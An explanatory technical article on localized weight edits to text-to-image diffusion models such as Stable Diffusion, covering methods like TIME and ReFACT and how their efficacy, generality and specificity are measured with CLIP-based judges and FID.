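# Measuring specificity, generalization and side effects of localized text-to-image edits

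## What a localized edit is and what can go wrong with it

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, determine many details that the prompt leaves out. Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, draws red roses for the prompt "a pack of roses" and one particular man for "President of the United States". Someone running the model may want to change such an association because the president has left office, an artist objects to being imitated, or a game is set in a world where roses are blue. Retraining the model takes a lot of time and energy, and a localized edit takes less. It changes a small, chosen part of the model's weights or activations (the intermediate values computed as the model runs). The edit is meant to alter one concept, the target concept, and leave everything else as it was.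 *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov, 2023) does this for the roses with a method called TIME.

Editing a model is a different task from editing a picture. A picture editor takes an image and an instruction and returns a changed image, and "localization" in that field means finding the region to change. *Rethinking Where to Edit* (2026), for instance, constructs masks that keep an instruction-following editor from altering the rest of the image. Any side effects appear in that one image, where the user can see them. A model edit changes what the model will draw from then on, for everyone who uses the edited copy and over a range of prompts that nobody can list in full. To find its side effects, an evaluator has to choose prompts, generate images and judge them.

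### From prompt to image

Most of the founding experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5. Both follow the design in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021).

A text encoder first splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes an embedding for each one, a list of numbers that represents its meaning in context. Stable Diffusion uses the text encoder from CLIP, a pair of image and text networks trained on 400 million captioned web images to give matching images and captions similar vectors. This encoder processes text from left to right, so each embedding also carries information about the words before it. The embedding of "roses" in "a pack of blue roses" therefore differs from its embedding in "a pack of roses", and the edits described below depend on that difference.

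The image starts as random noise in a compressed grid called the latent. A denoising network called a UNet estimates the noise in the latent, the program removes part of that noise, and the cycle repeats, 50 times by default in Stable Diffusion 1.4. At each step the network makes one estimate with the prompt and one without it, and the program exaggerates the difference between them so that the image follows the prompt more closely. After the last step, a decoder expands the latent into a full image. A number called the seed fixes the starting noise, so an evaluator can start the original and edited models from identical noise and attribute any differences between the two images to the edit.

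Text reaches the UNet through its cross-attention layers. In each of them, two weight matrices, $W_K$ and $W_V$, turn every token embedding $c_i$ into a key $W_K c_i$ and a value $W_V c_i$. Each position in the developing image supplies a query. With the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and with $d$ for the length of a key, the layer computes

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V .$$

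The softmax turns the match between a position's query and each token's key into weights that sum to one. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes the output as a combination of the text's value vectors, weighted by how strongly image features and text embeddings correlate. For example, an image patch that is turning into petals draws mostly on the value vector for "roses". Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 16 cross-attention layers, and their key and value matrices make up 2.2% of the diffusion model's parameters.

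Image generators have since moved from UNets to diffusion transformers and, more recently, to autoregressive models that build a picture from coarse to fine. *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces this shift. Some of the newer models keep cross-attention, but FLUX, a large diffusion transformer, instead gives the text its own branch and updates it alongside the image from block to block.

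### Finding a site to edit

An editor needs to know which weights to change. The layer, block or group of neurons that a study identifies as controlling a concept is its located site. Two search methods shaped the field, and both need an automatic way to tell whether an image still shows the concept. They use the CLIP score, which Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, introduced for judging image captions. CLIP turns the image into a vector $v$ and the text into a vector $c$, and the score is

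$$\text{CLIP-S}(c,v) = 2.5 \cdot \max(\cos(c,v),\,0),$$

where $\cos(c,v)$ is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. In practice the cosine mostly falls between 0 and 0.4, and the factor 2.5 stretches that range to run from 0 to 1. Papers on editing often print values near 0.3 or near 30 for a good match. These look like the plain cosine, in the second case multiplied by 100.

Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, searched for the layers that carry a concept by comparing three kinds of run on a caption such as "A house in the style of Van Gogh". The clean run generated an image normally. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the embedding of "Van Gogh", and the style vanished from the image. Each restored run repeated the corrupted one but copied the activations of a single layer from the clean run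 at every denoising step. They counted that layer as carrying the concept if the CLIP score between the resulting image and the original caption rose past a threshold, which they had set with the help of human ratings. In the UNet, many scattered layers met the threshold, and the set differed between styles, objects, colours and actions. In the text encoder, only the first self-attention layer (a layer in which tokens exchange information with one another) met it, at the last token of the subject's name.

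*On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Rezaei and colleagues, 2024) found no such single site in the text encoders of SD-XL and DeepFloyd, two later models that do not rely on one CLIP encoder alone. Its replacement method, LocoGen, changes the prompt that a few adjacent cross-attention layers receive, rather than altering activations. Those layers receive "A house in the style of a painting", while the rest receive "A house in the style of Van Gogh". If Van Gogh's style disappears from the image, those few layers control it. The number of possible subsets grows exponentially with the number of layers, so LocoGen tests only runs of adjacent layers; 16 layers contain just 15 adjacent pairs. For a style or an object, it picks the run that gives the lowest average CLIP score with the original text. For a fact, such as who is president, it picks the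 run that gives the highest score with the corrected text. It tries short runs first and stops at the shortest length that meets a threshold. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, two layers were enough, starting at layer 8 for style and at layer 6 for objects and facts.

The two methods test different things. Restoring activations tests whether one layer can bring a concept back after noise has wiped out its name, while swapping prompts tests whether the concept disappears when a few layers never receive its name. Their results also differ. The 2023 search attributed much of the UNet's knowledge to layers other than cross-attention, which LocoGen cannot find because it searches only cross-attention layers. One practical reason for the narrower search is that the quick edit described below needs a weight matrix that acts directly on the text, and most of the UNet layers found by restoring activations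 contain further, nonlinear steps that rule the edit out. A located site is therefore the best candidate among the places a given method examines, and not necessarily the place where the model stores the concept.

Researchers also use prompt swapping as a check on newer models. Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, rank the blocks of PixArt-α, FLUX and SANA by how much the concept's tokens contribute to the image through attention. They then give the top-ranked blocks a neutral prompt, such as "a character" instead of "the Batman", and see whether the concept disappears from the image. Jiang and colleagues run the same kind of check on autoregressive models.

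Some editors use a site chosen by argument rather than by search. Orgad and colleagues reasoned that the keys and values in cross-attention are a natural place to change what a word stands for, because they depend only on the text, not on the image or the denoising step. TIME therefore edits the key and value matrices of all 16 cross-attention layers. In *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to read, from a model's activations, details that the prompt had left open, such as the colour of flowers or the gender of a person. The classifiers did better on activations taken after self-attention layers than after cross-attention layers, which complicates the argument for TIME's site, since an unstated rose colour is one of these details. Still, TIME does not need to intervene where the model settles unstated colours, because after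 the edit the word "roses" works much as if the user had typed the colour too.

### The closed-form edit

TIME and the two editing methods built on the searches above all change weights in the same way. They ask for a new matrix that treats the old wording as the old matrix treated the desired wording, and that otherwise moves as little as possible. For the roses, the source text is "a pack of roses" and the destination text is "a pack of blue roses". Let $c_i$ be the embedding of a source token and $c_i^*$ the embedding of the same token in the destination text. The token "blue" has no partner and drops out, but it has already coloured the embedding of "roses" that follows it. With $W$ for the old matrix and $v_i^* = W c_i^*$ for the output it gives to the destination token, the new matrix $W'$ minimizes

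$$\sum_i \lVert W' c_i - v_i^* \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W' - W \rVert^2 .$$

The first term pulls the output for plain "roses" towards the output for "blue roses". The second penalizes distance from the old weights, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily. Because the expression is quadratic in $W'$, a formula gives its minimum directly, with no training, which is what "closed-form" means here:

$$W' = \Big(\lambda W + \sum_i v_i^* c_i^\top\Big)\Big(\lambda I + \sum_i c_i c_i^\top\Big)^{-1}.$$

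TIME runs in about 0.4 seconds on one consumer graphics card. Diff-QuickFix, a 2023 method by Basu and colleagues, applies the formula to one output matrix in the first self-attention layer of the text encoder. LocoEdit, the companion of LocoGen, applies it to the key and value matrices of the layers that LocoGen selects.

Other localized edits don't use a closed-form formula. Zarei and colleagues fine-tune only the blocks they have located, and the LocoGen paper also tries switching off a few dozen neurons while the model runs. The closed-form edit still shows the risk of side effects most clearly, because the new matrix multiplies the embedding of every word in every later prompt, while the objective includes only a handful of those words.

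### How an edit can fail

An edit meant to make roses blue may work for the prompt "a pack of roses" and little else. "A vase of roses" or "a rose bush in the rain" still produces red roses, and so does an indirect prompt that describes the flower without naming it. Few users will type the exact words used to make the edit, so for them it changes almost nothing. This failure matters more in concept erasure, which aims to stop the model from producing a concept at all, because any phrasing the edit misses still produces the artist's style or person's face it was meant to remove.

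The edit may also change things it should leave alone. Poppies are a neighbouring concept, close to roses in meaning and looks, and a field of them should stay red. What the edit should change is partly a matter of choice, since one person might want rose-patterned wallpaper to turn blue and another might not. An evaluator has to decide such cases before counting errors.

An edit can fail when a prompt combines several concepts, even if each concept comes out right alone. After an edit that turns roses blue, a prompt for roses in a white vase may produce a blue vase. This is attribute leakage, in which an attribute of the edited concept appears on another object. A prompt for roses beside poppies may make both flowers blue or leave out the poppies. A prompt that explicitly asks for red roses may still produce blue ones.

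Finally, the edit can lower the quality of everything the model draws, so that a prompt about a railway station gives a blurred or distorted picture. The usual measure for this is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced for an earlier family of image generators. It compares two sets of images, usually generated pictures and real photographs. An image-recognition network, Inception-v3, turns each picture into a vector of features. For each set one computes the mean of these vectors and their covariance matrix, which records how the features vary together. With $m$ and $C$ for the generated set and $m_w$ and $C_w$ for the real one,

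$$\text{FID} = \lVert m - m_w \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(C + C_w - 2\,(C C_w)^{1/2}\right),$$

where $\mathrm{Tr}$ adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Lower is better, and two sets with the same mean and covariance score zero. The prompts do not enter the formula, so researchers usually report a CLIP score next to it, to check that the pictures still match their captions. Orgad and colleagues computed both on images for 30,000 captions from MS-COCO, a standard collection of captioned everyday photographs.

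Reducing one of these failures can make another worse. The unedited model keeps every poppy red and never draws a blue rose unasked, but it doesn't apply the edit. A model that paints all flowers blue applies the edit however a prompt about roses is phrased, but it also turns poppies blue. In the closed-form edit, $\lambda$ moves the result between such extremes. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (Kumar, Joly and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trade-off for closed-form erasure, where weak edits leave traces of the concept and strong ones damage the images. A score for one failure therefore means little without scores for the others from the same edited model at the same setting.

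## The basic test with edited, related and unrelated prompts

Researchers who edit facts in language models already gave each edit three separate scores. Efficacy is how often the edit works on the prompt used to make it. Generality is how often it works on related prompts that weren't used to make it. Specificity is how often prompts that should be unaffected still give the original kind of result. Orgad and colleagues applied these scores to image generation when they tested TIME. An evaluator of a language model can check whether the next word is the new fact, but for an image generator a person or a program has to judge from the picture whether, for example, the roses are blue.

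### One entry of the test set

Their test set, TIMED (short for TIME Dataset), has 147 entries, and a separate list of eight served for tuning. Each entry holds one pair of texts that defines the edit and ten pairs that test it. In the entry they print in full, a dog becomes a green dog:

| Use | Source text | Destination text |
|---|---|---|
| Edit | A dog | A green dog |
| Positive | A puppy | A green puppy |
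| Positive | An angry dog | A green angry dog |
| Positive | A bulldog | A green bulldog |
| Positive | A chihuahua | A green chihuahua |
| Positive | A pixel art of a dog | A pixel art of a green dog |
| Negative | A cat | A green cat |
| Negative | A bunny | A green bunny |
| Negative | A hyena | A green hyena |
| Negative | A fox | A green fox |
| Negative | A wolf | A green wolf |

The edit should affect the positive prompts but not the negative ones. The edited model receives only the source texts. The judge uses the destination texts, which describe what each picture would show if the edit had affected it.

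In *Implicit Priors Editing in Stable Diffusion via Targeted Token Adjustment*, He, Zhang and Zhao (2024) reused TIMED for their own method but objected to some of its entries. They held that "puppy" and "dog" mean different things, which makes a puppy a doubtful positive. They found "subway" ambiguous between transport and food, and thought a blue banana too unnatural for the model to handle. They removed 27 entries, including the green dog, before a test that applies many edits to one model.

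### From 147 entries to 104

Orgad and colleagues had already shortened the list for another reason. TIME uses only text and cannot enable a model to draw something new, so they checked whether the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 could draw the desired result when prompted for it explicitly. For each entry, they generated 24 images from each of the five positive destination prompts, such as "A green bulldog". They then used CLIP to classify each image as a better fit for the destination text or the source text. They kept an entry if at least 80% of its images fitted the destination text better, which removed 43 entries and left 104.

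### The forced choice and the three scores

The test starts from a clean copy of the model for every entry. The evaluator applies that entry's edit and then generates 24 images, each from a different seed, for each of the 11 source texts. That makes 264 images per edit and 27,456 for all 104 edits. The evaluator classifies each image by CLIP forced choice, which uses CLIP to compare the image with the prompt's source and destination texts and selects the closer one.

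Let $s_p$ and $d_p$ be the source and destination texts of a test prompt $p$, and let $x_{p,r}$ be the image that the edited model draws from $s_p$ with seed $r$. The share of images that go to the destination text is

$$D(p) = \frac{1}{24}\sum_{r=1}^{24} \mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{CLIP}(x_{p,r}, d_p) > \mathrm{CLIP}(x_{p,r}, s_p)\big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. For $N$ entries, with $e$ for the edit prompt of an entry, $P$ for its five positives and $M$ for its five negatives,

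$$\text{Efficacy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{entries}} D(e), \qquad \text{Generality} = \frac{1}{5N}\sum_{\text{entries}}\sum_{p \in P} D(p),$$

$$\text{Specificity} = 1 - \frac{1}{5N}\sum_{\text{entries}}\sum_{p \in M} D(p).$$

CLIP assigns every picture to one of the two texts, even if the picture is blurred or shows neither a cat nor anything green.

### Reading a score between baseline and oracle

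Two sets of scores from the unedited model give the results a scale. For the unedited baseline, the original model receives the source texts throughout. For the oracle, it receives the destination texts on the edit prompt and the positives ("A green puppy"), and the plain source texts on the negatives ("A cat"). The oracle thus stands for a user who spells out the desired change every time and never asks for it by mistake. Orgad and colleagues report these percentages, with standard deviations over seeds:

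| | Unedited baseline | Oracle | Edited with TIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 10.50 ± 3.27 | 98.08 ± 1.10 | 88.10 ± 2.85 |
| Generality | 12.33 ± 1.11 | 94.72 ± 1.21 | 69.04 ± 2.15 |
| Specificity | 90.13 ± 1.50 | 90.13 ± 1.50 | 68.34 ± 2.07 |

The unedited baseline cannot have side effects, but its specificity is 90.13 rather than 100 because CLIP assigned about 10% of the images to the destination text. Sometimes the model adds the attribute by chance, and sometimes CLIP is wrong. A cat photographed on a lawn, for example, could pull CLIP towards "A green cat". The same two causes explain the baseline's efficacy score of 10.50. On the negative prompts, the oracle and the baseline are the same model with the same prompts, so their specificity scores must match. An edit with no side effects would score about 90. A higher score would mean that the edit had pushed neighbouring concepts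 away from the new attribute, which is also a side effect.

Efficacy and generality are easier to interpret as a share of the distance from baseline to oracle:

$$\frac{88.10 - 10.50}{98.08 - 10.50} = 0.89, \qquad \frac{69.04 - 12.33}{94.72 - 12.33} = 0.69.$$

On the prompt used for the edit, TIME achieves 89% of what spelling out the change would achieve, and on related prompts 69%. Specificity falls from 90.13% to 68.34%. After the edit, about 32% of the images of neighbouring concepts are assigned to the destination text, but about 10% were before it, so the edit added about 22 images in every hundred. This is a net figure, so if some images moved the other way, more than 22 changed. Comparing the two models seed by seed would count both movements, which the averages don't separate.

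Specificity in this form also detects damage only when the edited attribute shows up in pictures for other prompts. Suppose the green-dog edit made the model draw a brown dog for "A cat". CLIP would have to choose between "A cat" and "A green cat" and might well choose "A cat", so the picture would count as unaffected. He and colleagues show a real case of damage that fits neither text. After they used TIME to turn bears into polar bears, a prompt for a panda gave a panda's head on a polar bear's body. Their version of the test uses the texts "a panda" and "a polar panda" for that prompt, and neither describes the picture.

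Because of the filtering, the scores apply only to edits whose result Stable Diffusion 1.4 can already draw on request and CLIP can recognize, rather than to all 147 edits. The 43 missing entries were probably harder, since Orgad and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between the oracle's performance and TIME's success. If TIME had failed on every positive prompt in those entries, generality over the full list would have been 49% instead of 69%. The filter also raises the oracle's own score of 94.72, which is averaged only over entries where the oracle had already reached 80% on the same measure. The filter is still reasonable, because an edit can hardly succeed if the model cannot draw green bulldogs, and a failure there would be little evidence about the editing method. But someone who wants to know how often a requested edit will work needs the rate over all requests, including those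 the filter removes.

### RoAD and the results for ReFACT

TIMED mostly tests edits that add an attribute to an object. In *ReFACT*, Arad, Orgad and Belinkov (2023) compiled the Roles and Appearances Dataset (RoAD) to test edits that entirely change who holds an office or what an object looks like. It has 100 entries, 90 for testing and 10 for tuning. They used it to test their method, ReFACT, which changes one weight matrix in one layer of the text encoder, or 0.24% of the model's parameters.

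In one role entry, "The Prince of Wales" changes from Prince Charles to Prince William. Four of the five positives put the title in a new setting, such as "The Prince of Wales in the park", and the fifth is "Heir apparent to the British throne". The negatives are Prince Charles, the Queen, Prince Harry, the Duke of Edinburgh and the Duchess of Cambridge. After the edit, the model must still draw Charles when a prompt names him.

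The texts that CLIP chooses between also differ from TIMED's. For the prompt about the park, they are "Prince Charles in the park" and "Prince William in the park", without the words "Prince of Wales". For the negatives, they are, for example, "Prince Harry" and "Prince William". Appearance entries, such as a computer that becomes a laptop, still use the prompt itself as the old text, as in TIMED.

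Arad and colleagues ran both datasets with 25 seeds and a larger CLIP model as judge:

| Dataset | Model | Efficacy | Generality | Specificity | "F1" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIMED | Unedited baseline | 4.27 | 6.21 | 95.68 | 24.37 |
| TIMED | Oracle | 97.04 | 93.26 | 95.68 | 94.46 |
| TIMED | TIME | 83.23 | 64.08 | 75.95 | 69.76 |
| TIMED | ReFACT | 98.19 | 88.02 | 79.18 | 83.48 |
| RoAD | Unedited baseline | 1.15 | 3.76 | 99.36 | 19.32 |
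| RoAD | Oracle | 98.13 | 96.68 | 99.36 | 98.01 |
| RoAD | TIME | 52.18 | 42.74 | 75.36 | 56.75 |
| RoAD | ReFACT | 93.38 | 86.80 | 95.44 | 91.01 |

The last column needs care. In classification, F1 is a harmonic mean, but Arad and colleagues define theirs as the geometric mean of generality and specificity. For ReFACT on TIMED,

$$\sqrt{88.02 \times 79.18} = 83.48,$$

while the harmonic mean would be 83.37. The two hardly differ when the scores are close together, but they do when one score is very low. The unedited baseline on TIMED gets 24.37 from the geometric mean and would get 11.66 from the harmonic one. Orgad and colleagues used the harmonic mean to choose TIME's settings, so combined scores from the two papers are not on the same scale. Efficacy enters neither.

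ReFACT's efficacy on TIMED is slightly above the oracle's, though the gap is smaller than the oracle's standard deviation of 2.35 over seeds. The oracle is an upper reference rather than a strict limit, because even a prompt that spells out the change can fail.

TIME's specificity on TIMED rose from 68.34 in the first paper to 75.95 in the second, which used a new judge and seeds. The baseline also rose, from 90.13 to 95.68, so TIME scored 21.8 points below it in the first test and 19.7 points below it in the second. A third test, by He and colleagues, used the original type of judge and found a loss of 22.1 points. The distance from the baseline is therefore better for comparing results across papers than the score itself, which depends partly on the version of CLIP.

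The comparison between the two methods on RoAD is less even than it appears in the table. TIME matches the words that the source and destination texts share, and "Apple" and "Avocado" share none. Arad and colleagues adapted TIME for RoAD. For roles, they rewrote the text as "Joe Biden as the President of the United States", and for appearances, they edited only the padding that fills up a short prompt. The low scores show that TIME doesn't extend well to these edits, but they aren't evidence of how well it does the task it was designed for.

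### What the spread over seeds leaves out

The figure after each ± in TIME's results measures how much a score varies with the starting noise, as if the whole test were run 24 times with a different seed each time and the same edits, prompts and judge. Readers usually want to know how much the score would vary with different edits, which this figure does not measure.

TIME's generality of 69.04% could arise in very different ways. Every edit might work on about 69% of its images. Or 69% of the edits might work perfectly and the rest not at all. In the first case, another list of 104 edits would give nearly the same average. In the second, the standard error of the average would be

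$$\sqrt{\frac{0.69 \times 0.31}{104}} \approx 0.045,$$

or 4.5 percentage points, and a 95% interval would reach about nine points either way. No other distribution of edits with the same average gives a larger standard error, so the true one lies somewhere between the two cases. Success certainly varied: Orgad and colleagues show edits that came out too weak and others that came out too strong at the same setting, and their correlation of 0.73 would be impossible if every edit did equally well.

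The formula also assumes that the edits are unrelated to one another, but some of TIMED's are related. Five of the 104 turn a male Harry Potter character into a woman, and seven associate a fast-food chain with pizza or sushi. If TIME fails on one edit in such a group, it will probably fail on others, so the 104 edits provide less information than 104 unrelated ones would.

Prompts are another source of variation. Five positive prompts are a small sample of the ways people might mention a dog. In separate experiments on gender and professions, Orgad and colleagues found women in 36% of the images for "A painting of a baker" and in 76% for "a baker in the workplace". A different choice of five prompts could change an entry's score substantially, and running more seeds would not reveal this.

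These gaps matter most when the difference between methods is small. On TIMED, ReFACT leads TIME by 24 points in generality, which is too much to be explained by the choice of entries, but by only three points in specificity. With about a hundred edits, the standard error for a single score of 79% could be as large as four points, so the published averages cannot establish that ReFACT is more specific on this dataset. Since both methods ran on the same list, a better analysis would compute the difference between them for each edit, then resample whole edits to get a confidence interval.

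The tuning lists are smaller still. Orgad and colleagues chose $\lambda = 0.1$ with a few rephrasings of the edit prompt because this combination had the best harmonic mean on eight entries, 66.58, compared with 66.26 for $\lambda = 0.01$ without rephrasings. Arad and colleagues chose layer 9 of the text encoder for TIMED, which had a combined score of 0.817, compared with 0.816 for layer 10. On lists this short, such small differences don't show that one setting or site is better. Large effects are still clear on the same lists. When Orgad and colleagues raised $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 100,000, generality fell from 67.8% to 33.1%, while specificity rose only from 65.4% to 74.5%.

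### Later uses of the protocol

In *Pioneering Reliable Assessment in Text-to-Image Knowledge Editing*, Gu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) kept the same datasets but changed the criterion for a successful edit. They argued that an image can be closer to the new person than to the old one and still not look like the new person, so they replaced the forced choice with a threshold. An image passes only if its CLIP score with the target text is no more than two standard deviations below the average for images that the unedited model generates from that text. Under this criterion, ReFACT's efficacy fell to 65.38% on TIMED and 39.11% on RoAD, and TIME overtook it on TIMED with 84.52%. Much of ReFACT's apparent success had come from images that were closer to the new person than to the old one but did not meet the threshold.

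The threshold has its own weakness. The unedited model, which is the baseline, already passes 50.85% of the time on TIMED's positives, presumably because a picture of an ordinary dog is fairly close to the text "a green dog". Under this rule, TIME's generality of 79.06% and ReFACT's 70.87% are 28 and 20 points above the baseline.

Gu and colleagues also built a dataset, CAKE, whose negative prompts are worded similarly to the edit. After an edit to "the president of the United States", for example, they test prompts for the country's flag and currency. With the same threshold rule, ReFACT's specificity was 88.87% on RoAD and 31.19% on CAKE. A specificity score therefore depends heavily on which negatives the evaluator picks.

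He and colleagues followed the original protocol more closely in December 2024, with the 104 filtered entries and the same type of CLIP judge. Their method, EmbEdit, changes no layer of the network. It adjusts only the vector that represents the edited word on entry to the text encoder, 768 numbers in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They also tested the larger SD-XL:

| Model | Version | Efficacy | Generality | Specificity |
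|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Unedited baseline | 11.04 | 12.01 | 88.56 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | TIME | 87.17 | 69.93 | 66.49 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | EmbEdit | 93.18 | 82.74 | 77.09 |
| SD-XL | Unedited baseline | 8.67 | 8.23 | 94.20 |
| SD-XL | TIME | 81.01 | 51.43 | 79.35 |
| SD-XL | EmbEdit | 92.86 | 77.86 | 87.71 |

For Stable Diffusion 1.4, TIME's scores are within two points of the original ones, which suggests that other groups can reproduce the test. He et al. describe EmbEdit as free of side effects because a prompt without the edited word gives exactly the same image as before. On such prompts, specificity should equal the baseline, but EmbEdit's average specificity is 11 points lower. Unless the two runs differed in some other way, the loss must come from negatives that share a word with the edit. They describe one such case, in which changing "ice cream"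 to strawberry ice cream also gave "a bucket of ice" the strawberry colour.

Two of the same researchers used RoAD again the following year to test whether edits last. In *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) edited Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SD-XL with ReFACT, then trained the edited models further, mainly on 1,220 captioned pictures in the style of the manga Naruto. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, efficacy, generality and specificity all fell, but many edits survived. Efficacy on that model was still between 82% and 84% after training with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. The researchers also tested a model with the extra training but no edit, a control that the original protocol did not need. Without it, they could not have told whether a fall in specificity came from the edit or from the new drawing style.

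Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) changed the protocol further in *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* They studied models that handle text and images in one network, editing a fact through text alone and then checking whether it appeared in pictures. Their benchmark, UniKE, has 2,971 edits, about 20 times as many as TIMED. Its image prompts never mention the old or the new value. They scored each picture yes or no with a question-answering model, instead of using CLIP to choose between two texts. They also filtered edits differently, keeping those whose result would be visible in a picture, whether or not a particular model can draw it.

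Text efficacy reached about 92%, but the best overall accuracy in directly generated images was 18.5%, so for these models high text efficacy does not show that the images have changed. UniKE also tests its attribute edits on harder prompts that should reflect the edit, in up to four stages, from the object alone to a product made from it. Its main metrics cover text efficacy, the model's written reasoning and image accuracy. None measures specificity on unrelated image prompts, so an editor that turned every fruit blue could still do well on an edit that makes apples blue.

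## CLIP as the judge and its blind spots

Most of the scores for editing methods so far come from CLIP, which researchers use in three different ways. An absolute score measures how similar the edited model's images are to one text, usually the name of the concept that the edit should remove. A before-and-after change compares that score with the original model's. A forced choice, as in the tests of TIME and ReFACT, records which of two texts is closer to an image. Let $s$ be the CLIP score, $x$ an image from the original model, $x'$ an image from the edited model, $o$ the old text and $n$ the new one. For one image, the three measures are

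$$s(x',o), \qquad s(x',o)-s(x,o), \qquad \mathbf{1}\big[s(x',n)>s(x',o)\big].$$

Evaluators average each of them over many images. The same edit can do well on one and badly on another.

### The president example

The 2023 tests of Diff-QuickFix, which edits the text encoder, provide enough numbers to compare all three. Basu and colleagues used the method to update outdated facts, such as Donald Trump being president of the United States, to correct ones, such as Joe Biden being president. They scored the images against a caption that stated the old fact and a caption that stated the new one:

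| Images from | Old caption | New caption | New minus old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.28 | 0.22 | −0.06 |
| Edited model | 0.23 | 0.29 | +0.06 |

The edited model's score of 0.23 with the old caption means little by itself, because CLIP scores even a wrong caption well above zero. For comparison, the original model's images showed the old president and still scored 0.22 with the caption about the new one. Both captions mention the presidency, so a picture of either man probably fits both to some degree. A score of 0.23 is therefore about what one would expect if the edited model's images showed the new president.

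The fall after the edit is 0.05. Before the edit, 0.06 separated the right caption from the wrong one, so there was little room for a larger fall.

A forced choice depends on the last column, where the sign flips. The averages don't show how many images came to favour the new caption. If 86% of the edited model's images favoured the new caption by 0.08 and the other 14% still favoured the old one by 0.06, the average would also be +0.06. Only a count of individual images, which a forced choice provides, can distinguish this case from an edit that worked every time.

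### Removal or ruin

If the paper had given only the scores for the old caption, the fall from 0.28 to 0.23 could mean that the model now draws Joe Biden. It could also mean that the model draws an unknown man at a lectern, an empty office or coloured noise, since none of these matches a caption about Donald Trump. Noise might even score lowest. In this example, the score for the new caption resolves the ambiguity, because noise would not have raised it from 0.22 to 0.29.

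For styles and objects, Basu and colleagues had no new fact to test, so they scored the images only against the removed concept. They held that a low score "indicates correct edits" and printed sample pictures next to the scores. By the scores alone, a model that produced only noise would also count as correctly edited.

In the LocoGen paper, Basu and colleagues applied their closed-form edit to DeepFloyd, and prompts about Van Gogh then produced images with no recognizable content. They also removed artists' styles from Stable Diffusion 1.5 by switching off up to 100 of the 1,280 neurons in the located layers. Switching off more neurons removed more of the style but also lowered image quality. They measured success by the fall in CLIP score with the text "style of" followed by the artist's name. Lower image quality can also reduce that score, so it cannot show how much of the fall came from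 removing the style.

A simple safeguard is to also score the images against the part of the prompt that the edit should preserve. If an edit removes Van Gogh's style from "a house in the style of Van Gogh", the score with "Van Gogh" should fall while the score with "a house" stays about the same. Even this check can miss damage. When Arad and colleagues used TIME for the edits in RoAD, a task it was not designed for, some of the resulting images were incoherent, and FID on everyday captions rose from 12.67 to 17.56. The average CLIP score with those captions barely changed, from 26.50 to 26.42. An average over thousands of images can hide a few ruined ones, and a badly drawn picture can still score well if it contains the right objects.

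A small drop in CLIP score is also ambiguous. LocoEdit lowered the score for objects less than the methods Basu and colleagues compared it with, which makes it the weaker editor if a lower score is better. They attributed the difference to LocoEdit changing certain features of an object rather than the whole object, which they said is enough to remove what is trademarked. Their edits turned Snoopy into a dog, Nemo into a fish and R2-D2 into a robot. An ordinary cartoon dog is still fairly similar to the text "Snoopy", so a successful edit of this kind may lower the score only slightly.

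The explanation is plausible, but the score alone cannot confirm it. An average drop of 0.03 could come from a moderate change in every picture, or from a complete change in half of them and none in the rest. The second result would be much worse for the trademark owner, because half the pictures would be unchanged. A forced choice between "Snoopy" and "a dog" would measure the aim of the edit more directly, and the share of images assigned to each label would distinguish the two cases.

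### One editor under two versions of CLIP

CLIP is a family of models, and the choice of version affects the results. Orgad and colleagues judged TIME with a small version, ViT-B/32, and Arad and colleagues later judged it on the same dataset with the LAION project's much larger ViT-G/14. Between the two papers, TIME's specificity rose from 68.34% to 75.95% but its efficacy fell, as if the edits had become more precise but weaker.

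Both shifts make sense once all the results are expressed as the share of images that CLIP assigned to the destination text, such as "A green dog" or "A green cat":

| Model and prompts | ViT-B/32 | ViT-G/14 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited, edit prompt | 10.50 | 4.27 | −6.23 |
| Unedited, positives | 12.33 | 6.21 | −6.12 |
| Unedited, negatives | 9.87 | 4.32 | −5.55 |
| TIME, edit prompt | 88.10 | 83.23 | −4.87 |
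| TIME, positives | 69.04 | 64.08 | −4.96 |
| TIME, negatives | 31.66 | 24.05 | −7.61 |
| Oracle, edit prompt | 98.08 | 97.04 | −1.04 |
| Oracle, positives | 94.72 | 93.26 | −1.46 |

The larger CLIP version chose the destination text less often in every row. This raises specificity on negative prompts and lowers efficacy and generality on the others. The two versions' results differ mostly on less clear images, and are nearly the same on the oracle's images, which come from prompts that spell out the change.

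Subtracting the unedited baseline brings TIME's other scores under the two versions of CLIP closer together, as it did for specificity. TIME raised the share on the edit prompt by 77.6 points under the small version and 79.0 under the large one, and the share on positives by 56.7 and 57.9 points.

The second team used a different judge and also generated its own images, so some of the shift may be chance. A clean comparison would score the same images with both versions of the judge, and would also need human labels. The lower baseline under ViT-G/14 may mean that this version makes fewer mistakes, but a bias towards the plainer text would produce the same pattern.

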